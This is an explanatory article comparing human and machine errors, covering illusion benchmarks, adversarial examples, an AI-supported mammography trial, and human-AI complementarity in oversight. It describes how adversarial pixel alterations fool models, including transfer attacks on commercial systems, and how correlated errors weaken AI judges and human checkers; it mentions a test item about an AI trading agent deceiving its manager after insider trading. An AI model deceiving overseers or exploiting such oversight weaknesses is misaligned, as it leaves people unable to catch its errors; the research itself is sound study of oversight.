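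Xu and colleagues ranked 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how difficult they were for people. Comparing the strongest setting of each distortion would be misleading, because a strong blur can be much harder to see through than strong noise. To put every distortion on one scale, they converted people's accuracy *a* to log-odds, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), subtracted this from the log-odds for undistorted pictures, and divided the difference by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures.

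Researchers compared 31 models with people on this scale. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. Under moderate distortion, several models gave wrong answers similar to people's, but overall no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Which type of model erred most like people depended on how hard the pictures were.

| Type of model | How it processes a picture | Moderately hard pictures | Very hard pictures |
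|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Combines small local patterns into larger ones | More human-like errors than vision transformers | Least human-like errors |
| Vision transformer | Relates all parts of the picture to each other from the start | Least human-like errors | About as human-like as CLIP and BLIP |
| CLIP and BLIP | Learned to match pictures with captions | Among the most human-like | Among the most human-like |

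CLIP and BLIP are older vision-language models, not chat assistants like GPT-5. Under severe blur or noise, the errors of convolutional networks had almost nothing in common with people's. These networks tend to rely on texture, which blur removes. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but their errors on moderately hard pictures were the least human-like. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's errors more like people's.

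The three types also learned from different data, so we can't tell whether their design or training explains the ranking. Only four people saw each distortion at each strength. The models' ranking is therefore less certain than the gap between models and people, as it was in the results Klein and colleagues reanalysed.

### When machines recognise more than people

Machines used to do much worse than people on distorted pictures. Part of their improvement may have come from training on web pictures that were already blurred or badly compressed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on six strange new distortions. One rebuilds a picture out of small tiles from other photographs, and another covers most of the picture with stickers.

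Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, giving 11,400 answers. Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general models from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five strengths of each distortion. EVA-02 is a large image classifier.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | GPT-4o |
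|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 54.1 |

EVA-02 beat the average person on every distortion and the best person on four of the six. Each participant saw only two kinds of distortion, so the overall score for the "best person" combines results from several people.

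A model can score higher without recognizing the object better. The stickers hid between 66% and 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models used what remained of the background. A classifier that labels a photo "fish" because it detects water will be right about most photos of fish, but it may fail on a fish on a plate.

Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, which would be 1 if models and people made errors on exactly the same pictures. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in their chart (0 to 0.4 in their main text), and they conclude that the models use different strategies from people. But only one person saw each picture, so they couldn't measure how consistent people were with one another. A large gap in accuracy also limits how high error consistency can be. Xu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence on this point because it includes a human baseline.

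If these systems had mainly copied mistakes from people's labels and captions, we would expect their errors to overlap with people's more than they do.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe pictures. On a harder set of photographs, earlier models often recognised something important, such as the people in the picture, but failed to mention it. Newer models rarely made this error.

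### Recalling famous illusions

When a vision-language model gives the same answer to an illusion as people do, it may have learned from captions how such pictures look to people. Or it may have recognised a famous illusion and repeated an explanation from articles about it. It may have developed the same visual shortcuts as people because it learned from similar scenes. It may also be unable to make out the detail that matters, and be guessing.

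Recall is the easiest of these to test, because an experimenter can alter a famous figure so that the usual explanation becomes false. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs of equal size look unequal because small discs surround one and large discs surround the other. If the experimenter makes one of the central discs much larger, people notice, but a model that merely recognises the figure will still label the two as equal.

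In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 classic illusions in this way and tested 15 models from 2025. A model scored only if it answered both a question and its opposite correctly, such as whether two discs were the same and whether they were different. The researchers also made control pictures without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

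| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 4 | 97 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 21 | 92 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68 | 28 | 89 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 51 | 84 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22 | 14 | 74 | 11 |

A model that always called the shapes equal would score 100% on the original illusions and 0% on the altered ones, and GPT-5 came close to these scores. It repeated a correct explanation where it no longer applied, as did the models that gave the famous answer to the golden sheep problem. This is different from the mistake people make with the illusions.

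Recall doesn't account for all of GPT-5's errors, since the model also got about half of the altered controls wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore divide a model's drop on the illusions by its drop on the controls. GPT-5's ratio is 87.3/44.3, or about 2, which suggests that the familiar figure greatly increased its errors. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 1. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored only 0.13, because it did badly on altered pictures whether or not they contained an illusion. Sun and colleagues conclude that different models fail for different reasons, and that the smallest ones mainly have trouble seeing.

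The researchers also told the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score then rose by 64 percentage points on the altered pictures but fell by 84 on the originals. These scores don't show whether it had begun to respond to the illusion as people do or had just switched from calling everything equal to calling everything different.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found the same tendency in Google's Gemini Flash models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Without tools, the models were almost always right about genuine illusions but did well below chance on altered ones, where they answered that the illusion still held. Wang and Wang attribute this to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. They think the models are unlikely to have inherited human perception, because an illusion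 can fool people in either direction, whereas the models erred only towards answering that it held. The training-data explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining a model on more altered illusions.

Wang and Wang also let the models draw on the pictures. When asked whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. They then often called the original line straight, even though it visibly curved away from the one they had drawn. In a less convincing example, a model called two greys "effectively the same" when they differed by one level on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference few people could see.

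Models from 2024 had the same problem. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 about illusions and then about lookalikes in which one shape really was larger. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o answered correctly about both the real and the apparent sizes for 75% of the genuine illusions but 14% of their lookalikes. Claude 3.5 didn't get both right for any of the lookalikes. Among 52 people, the most common answer was right for every lookalike.

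Models can rely less on recall when photographs are unfamiliar. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 real-world pictures that mislead people through shadows, perspective or chance resemblances, and wrote more than 3,000 questions about them. Without written-out reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% correctly and GPT-5.5 59%. The researchers kept only pictures that had misled their human annotators at first glance, so these scores don't show that the models see worse than people.

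### An illusion that models could not name

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a little-known figure instead of a famous one in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*. A short sloping line sits inside a circle at the lower left, and 11 dots run down the right-hand edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Of 131 people who judged this by eye, only six gave the right answer when counting from the top, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dots.

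Five models saw the same picture and questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. On a scale from 0 (correct) to 10 (the greatest possible error), people averaged 4.2 and the models averaged between 4.9 and 7.8. The models chose the right dot in only two of 299 trials. In 80 attempts, four models from the same families never named the illusion, so they probably weren't recalling an article about it.

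Watanabe and colleagues then examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose parameters are public. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's activity, on the part of the model that processes images. One probe recovered the line's angle to within about 2° on average, and another located the target dot to within 0.7 of a dot. The model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and by 5.6 when it counted from the bottom.

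The model therefore contained the information about the line, and the error seems to arise later. The researchers estimated which digit the model favoured at each of the 64 layers of its language part. When its answer began "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, took the lead between layers 35 and 45, but 5 replaced it in later layers. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the late layers overwrite a correct answer with one that resembles human reports, and that the model learned this from people's descriptions of what they see.

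Their design allows a simpler explanation. Because the correct dot was at the top, any wrong answer had to be off in the same direction as people's answers, so a model that simply guessed a number near the middle would appear to share the human bias. The size of Qwen's errors fits this explanation, since they correspond to average answers of 5.2 when counting from the top and 5.4 when counting from the bottom, which are two different dots. The early lead of the digit 1 is also ambiguous, because it appeared just as clearly when the answer began "The topmost dot is the", where 1 is correct whatever the angle of the line. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should put the correct dot in the middle of the column, which would show whether the models share the human bias.

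Telling Qwen that the picture was an illusion, or asking it to judge only by the pixels, made no difference to the error. Trying 390 different introductions, including ones that described the observer as a sniper or an octopus, did not help either. A hint moved the average answer by only about one dot. When the researchers stated the correct answer outright, the average came close to it, at 1.35.

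### How a picture looks and what it shows

A question about an illusion can ask for the facts or for an impression. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) asked for each separately. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning. The questions ranged from one that included a false statement, through a neutral one, to one that gave the true answer.

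When asked which of two lines *is* longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When asked which line *looks* longer, the models mostly gave the illusory answer, and they did so 71% to 89% of the time even when told that the lines were equal. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines would also say that they are equal but that one looks longer, so it is hard to call these answers mistakes.

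Watanabe also drew each illusion in reverse, so that the other line should look longer, to see whether the answers depended on the drawing. A model that was merely biased toward answering "top" would choose the illusory side half the time across both versions. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning chose the illusory side in 85% of the answers that named a side. In total, the drawing itself affected the answers for 16 of the 25 illusions.

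The models' answers also depended partly on recognizing the figures. In the Kanizsa figure, discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the wedges outward, which removes the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. Four other figures gave similar results, at least for one of the models.

Watanabe did not test people on the new drawings, and he accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such pictures. The results also don't show that these newer models have overcome the weakness that Sun and colleagues found in GPT-5. Sonnet, and Haiku with reasoning, detected real differences of 10% almost every time, but in pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. The harder test is to detect real differences in pictures that include those elements.

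### Illusions without human descriptions

In *Illusory motion reproduced by deep neural networks trained for prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next frame of ordinary video. They then showed it the Rotating Snakes, a still picture whose rings appear to turn. The frames it predicted contained rotation in the direction that people report. When shown a similar picture that looks still to people, the network predicted no rotation. It had never received a caption or a label, so it can't have learned the illusion from people's descriptions.

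The network most likely developed this error independently, as a by-product of learning to anticipate movement. The result may not be robust, however. *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (Kirubeswaran and Storrs, 2023) reports mixed results from tests of similar networks on related pictures.

In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe image classifiers that had learned only to name objects in natural photographs, some of which responded to classic illusions of brightness or size much as people do. The human labels they learned from, such as "cat", contain no information about which grey patch looks lighter. Yang and colleagues suggest that brains and networks develop similar shortcuts because both must extract useful information from limited input and both learn from similar scenes.

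So some machine illusions don't depend on anything inherited from human writing. A vision-language model might give a human-like answer because it learned the answer from human writing or because the illusion arose independently, so the answer is weak evidence for either explanation.

### How adversarial examples arise

Training adjusts a network's parameters to make the correct label more probable. An attacker can use almost the same procedure to adjust an image's pixels instead, making a wrong label more probable. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine misclassifies it.

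Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After they added a faint pattern that people could not see, the network classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

They attributed this to the large number of pixels. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose that a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each number with a positive weight by 1 and lowers each number with a negative weight by 1. Nobody would notice such small changes, but together they raise the score by 0.01 × 150,528, or about 1,505. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 4. Real networks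 are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes roughly as a weighted sum would.

Attackers can also fool networks without starting from a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated patterns that looked like television static to people, but networks classified them as robins or armadillos with more than 99% confidence.

Many people took such results as proof that machine vision is fundamentally unlike ours. Anyone can see that the altered panda is a panda, and even a tired or careless person would not mistake static for an armadillo. If machines usually get the right answer by relying on patterns that mean nothing to us, then their agreement with people on ordinary photographs is shallow.

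The patterns do carry useful information, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered pictures until a network misclassified them, for instance a dog as a cat. They labelled each picture with the wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. To a person, the training set would have looked like dogs labelled "cat". Yet the new network classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The faint patterns must therefore be signs of a cat that also occur in normal photographs, although people make little or no use of them.

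### How people respond to adversarial examples

Comparisons of people and machines on these pictures have often been unfair. The network had to choose from a list of labels, whereas people could say they saw static. The network also answered after a single pass, while people could keep looking.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether alterations designed to fool several networks would also fool people who saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and they made more mistakes on the altered pictures. The same alteration caused fewer mistakes when it was turned upside down before being added, so the errors did not come just from making the picture messier. When the picture belonged to neither category, people tended to choose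 the one that the alteration was designed to make the networks choose. However, the alterations were large enough to see, and people who can look for longer are rarely fooled.

In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people static-like patterns and similar images, and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen for each. In one experiment with two options, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People can evidently see some resemblance to an armadillo in a pattern without believing it is one.

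In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) dispute how much this shows. They reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They found that agreement between people and machines was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had suggested, and that it depended on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters chose. People didn't agree with the machines at all on pictures generated by some well-known methods.

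The strongest evidence that people respond to the faint patterns comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The study showed people two copies of one photograph, such as a vase of flowers. One copy was altered to make networks more likely to answer "cat", and the other was altered towards a different category, but both still plainly showed a vase. People could look for as long as they liked before saying which copy was more cat-like. They chose the cat alteration slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

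Lepori and Firestone (2020) found something similar in hearing. *Can you hear me now?* concerns recordings that speech-recognition systems accept as commands but that people had described as meaningless noise. Listeners usually couldn't write down the words. In more sensitive tests, however, they could often tell the recordings from closely matched sounds that contained no speech. They could also complete common phrases and solve simple sums presented in the recordings. Asking people to write down what they heard had therefore underestimated their competence.

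This evidence counts against the claim, which Yang and colleagues still made in 2025, that pixel-level sensitivity has no human counterpart. But the effect is much smaller in people. An alteration that makes a network classify a picture as a gibbon with near certainty barely shifts people's guesses in a forced choice, and does not change how they would describe the picture.

Part of this difference may arise because researchers can use a network's parameters to calculate which pixel changes will mislead it. Nobody can do this for a brain, so stronger adversarial examples for people may exist that nobody knows how to make. But alterations calculated on one network often fool other networks whose parameters the researchers don't have, while affecting people only weakly.

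Recent commercial systems are also vulnerable. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% in attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attackers had no access to these models' parameters and calculated their alterations on other, public models. Models can also misread images without an attacker. In the 2026 illusion tests, Wang and Wang found that ordinary image compression sometimes left a faint grey fringe where two colours met, and Gemini Flash models mistook it for a real boundary.

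### Breast cancer screening

Few radiologists will meet adversarial examples in their daily work. The best evidence on whether AI can help people see better in practice comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

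In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays. In the other group, a program called Transpara first estimated the risk of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The program also supported the radiologists as they read, but it never worked alone.

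| | AI with radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives a 95% interval of 9% to 51%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. That difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

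Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the X-rays, while others appeared later. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports the two rates in the table. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that could be chance. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was appreciably worse than two radiologists, and the results showed that it wasn't.

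Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was about 80% with AI (6.4 out of 6.4 + 1.55) and about 74% without it (5.0 out of 5.0 + 1.76). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, describes this improvement as statistically significant. It adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. According to the trial's summary on cancer.fr, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

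MASAI tested radiologists and the program together, so it can't show how well the program detects cancer by itself. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with standard reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.04. The AI and the radiologists may have found different cancers, even though their totals were similar.

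## Whether people and AI systems catch each other's errors

If the AI and the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD missed different cancers, a hospital that used both could find more cancers than either would alone. Researchers call it *complementarity* when people and an AI system together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. This requires each to be right on some cases that the other gets wrong.

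When an AI system makes the kinds of mistakes people make, we know what to expect, but a person checking its work may make the same mistake and approve it. A checker is more likely to notice mistakes that people don't usually make, but those are harder to predict.

Schneier and Sanders's proposal to train models to make more human-like mistakes could work where the safeguard doesn't depend on a second person's judgement. For example, a second surgeon can overlook the same sponge as the first, but counting the sponges after an operation will reveal that one is missing even if the whole team believes it removed them all.

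### How often two judges err together

Suppose a person gets 10% of questions wrong and an AI system gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of questions. If their errors tend to fall on the same questions, the overlap is larger. With error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and a correlation of *r* between the errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

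For two equally accurate judges, *r* equals error consistency. In this example, a correlation of 0.4 raises the share of questions that both judges get wrong by about 2.6 percentage points, to about 3.1%. The table gives the results for 10,000 questions.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 50 | 312 |
| Only the AI wrong | 450 | 188 |
| Only the person wrong | 950 | 688 |
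| Both right | 8,550 | 8,812 |

Suppose a person catches an AI's error whenever their own answer would have been right. The person then catches 90% of the AI's errors if the two make errors independently, but only 38% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, even though each is as accurate in the second case as in the first.

Whether a person could answer a question correctly alone doesn't always predict whether they will catch an AI's error on it. Some mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Few people can find the factors of a large number, but most can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. A person who would have answered correctly alone may also find the AI's wrong answer convincing.

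A checker who disagrees with the AI still has to work out which of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the person and the AI disagree on 1,400 of the 10,000 questions, and the AI is right on 950 of those. If the person always overruled the AI, the error rate would rise from the AI's 5% to the person's 10%.

A second person can settle the disagreements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and a machine first decide independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, another person breaks the tie. In the example with independent errors, if each question has only two possible answers, a tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time would get 140 of the 1,400 disagreements wrong. Adding the 50 shared errors gives an error rate of 1.9%, compared with 5% for the AI alone and 2.8% for a majority vote among three people who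 are each right 90% of the time.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing sets of decisions about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and whether offenders would be rearrested. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. They also calculated that this advantage depends on the judges making different errors. When all the judges decide nearly alike, the procedure can't beat both the majority vote and the machine alone.

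### People and AI on the same safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far people's errors overlap with those of recent models. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions in eight sets, most of them related to overseeing AI systems. For example, people judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which statements about a country's customs were true. Three people answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

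The table compares the committees with Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a share of all questions.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The human committees and Claude were about equally accurate, but they often got different questions right. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would score 78.0%. Still, their errors overlapped considerably. The committees were right on 37% of the questions Claude got wrong, compared with the 62.5% expected if the errors had been independent.

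The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41 on the questions set aside for testing, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People were therefore better partners for Claude than Gemini was, even though Gemini was slightly more accurate than people. People corrected more of Claude's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets.

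When the robot questions gave instructions that named specific objects and actions, people were more cautious than Claude, so their errors differed. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Claude would have carried out, while Claude correctly refused only two that people would have allowed. But Claude correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, while people correctly accepted only one that Claude refused.

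These figures probably overstate how much people would add in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and left out those that a model could already do nearly perfectly. The participants were paid online workers, so experts might catch more errors or different ones. Some of the "right" answers are open to dispute. In one set, participants had to say which of two chatbot replies another person had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation.

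### Deciding whose answer to use

To benefit when a person and an AI make different errors, an organisation has to choose between their answers on each question without knowing which is right. A common method, called routing, is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and use a person's otherwise.

In one study, fact-checking was more accurate when people judged the sentences an AI system was least confident about. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an AI system at fact-checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The system searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that matched its final verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's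 confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using people's answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new sentences. But a range of other cut-offs also gave better results than the AI alone.

The gain nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online workers on questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The model scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The experiment was too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

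The gain was limited because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and low confidence didn't identify those questions. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident for each type of task, it scored 37.7% and people scored 28.4%. Low confidence mostly indicated that a question was hard for both people and the model, whereas in the fact-checking experiment it indicated that people were likely to do better than the AI.

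In Shi and colleagues' study, people could have corrected more of the models' errors, but routing did no better at using those corrections. The study covered 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

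Confidence-based routing fails when a model is consistently wrong. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule kept Claude's wrong answer in 39 cases that people had judged correctly, because Claude had given that answer in all five attempts. Repeating a question reveals errors that vary between attempts, but it makes a systematic error look like a reliable answer.

### When people don't know how good the AI is

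A scientist who asks a new AI model to predict an experiment's result has no record of its accuracy on similar experiments. Can the scientist be sure that using the prediction will help? *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) answers this question for a simple setting in which a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity.

If the person knew exactly how the two estimates relate to the truth, any new information from the AI would be useful. Byun and Wilder suppose instead that the person knows only the minimum extent to which the AI's estimates track the truth. They prove that a rule for combining the estimates is then guaranteed to help if the two sets of errors are independent or negatively correlated, which means that the AI tends to err upwards when the person errs downwards. With positively correlated errors, such a guarantee exists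 only if

*γ* < *δ* × (the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is error)

Here *γ* is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and *δ* is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If *δ* is 0.5 and error makes up 10% of the variance in an expert's estimates, *γ* must be below 0.05. For a poor forecaster, whose estimates have 60% of their variance from error, *γ* only has to be below 0.3. A person who shares errors with the AI can therefore be sure of benefiting only if their own estimates are bad enough. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation.

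In one study, people's errors and those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were positively correlated, both in forecasts of real events and in predictions of the results of 43 survey experiments. The researchers tried several prompts meant to change this, such as asking a model to consider what others might have missed. The correlation turned negative in one of 12 cases, when they asked for contrarian predictions about the survey experiments.

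The contrarian predictions were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but combining them with people's predictions gave a slightly lower error than using the ordinary ones did. As with Claude's human partners, the less accurate source added more because its mistakes were different.

### How AI help affects human checkers

The people discussed so far answered without seeing the AI's answer. In practice, a checker usually sees it, which may make the checker's errors more like the AI's.

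Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help with other groups of people. In one, Claude offered up to three possible answers with a reason for each, in random order and without saying which it preferred. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, and people could change those answers.

People's overall accuracy hardly changed with help. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Claude's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on questions the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with Claude's help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's. This loss doesn't show in the overall figures because accuracy rose on questions the model got right. The share of all questions on which people could correct Claude fell from 12.7% to about 7% when they had its help.

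One question concerned an AI trading agent that had bought shares after tips from an insider and then reported the tips to its manager. All three people who worked alone said the report was not deceptive, which the dataset counts as correct. Three others, who saw Claude's reasons for and against, all called the report deceptive, though with less confidence. Claude had made the same mistake when it answered alone.

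Help from an AI can also mislead people who don't copy its conclusion. A question about a Danish film director required combining several birth dates. Gemini had identified the right director, but its helper showed people only some of the intermediate facts. Three people each started from a different fact and named a different wrong director.

We can't be sure how much of the fall in accuracy came from the help. Shi and colleagues collected the answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. The two assistants also couldn't search the web, while the versions of Claude and Gemini that answered alone could for two of the question sets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 percentage points when they saw Claude's list. Some of that fall may have come from the assistant's lack of web search.

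Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the checker sees. When Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance, so it's unclear whether people got better at catching its errors.

Jain and colleagues got a better result by showing fact-checkers search results and quotations but not the AI's verdict or reasoning. Giving this help only on the sentences the AI was unsure about raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Even the search results and quotations stopped helping as the fact-checkers became more practised.

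An organisation that wants an independent check could therefore record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, as in Berger and colleagues' procedure. This takes longer than asking the person to approve the AI's answer, but their agreement is then better evidence that the answer is right.

### AI systems checking each other

Companies increasingly use one AI system to check another because human checkers are slow and expensive. Even if the two models come from different companies, they may still make the same errors.

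Two papers from 2025 suggest that using one AI model to check another is less effective than it sounds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

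*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models with downloadable weights, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. The study extended error consistency to count whether two models favour the same wrong answer and how much probability each gives it, and compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers.

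The models in both papers are old, and there are other possible reasons for the trend. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, so two people who both answered wrongly would also pick the same option more than a third of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes. When two models give the right answer but the key is wrong, the comparison counts a shared error. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these faulty questions account for a larger share of the errors counted. The correlation of 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash at least suggests that newer models from different companies still share many errors.

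Shared errors distort the results when a model grades other models without an answer key. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is different.

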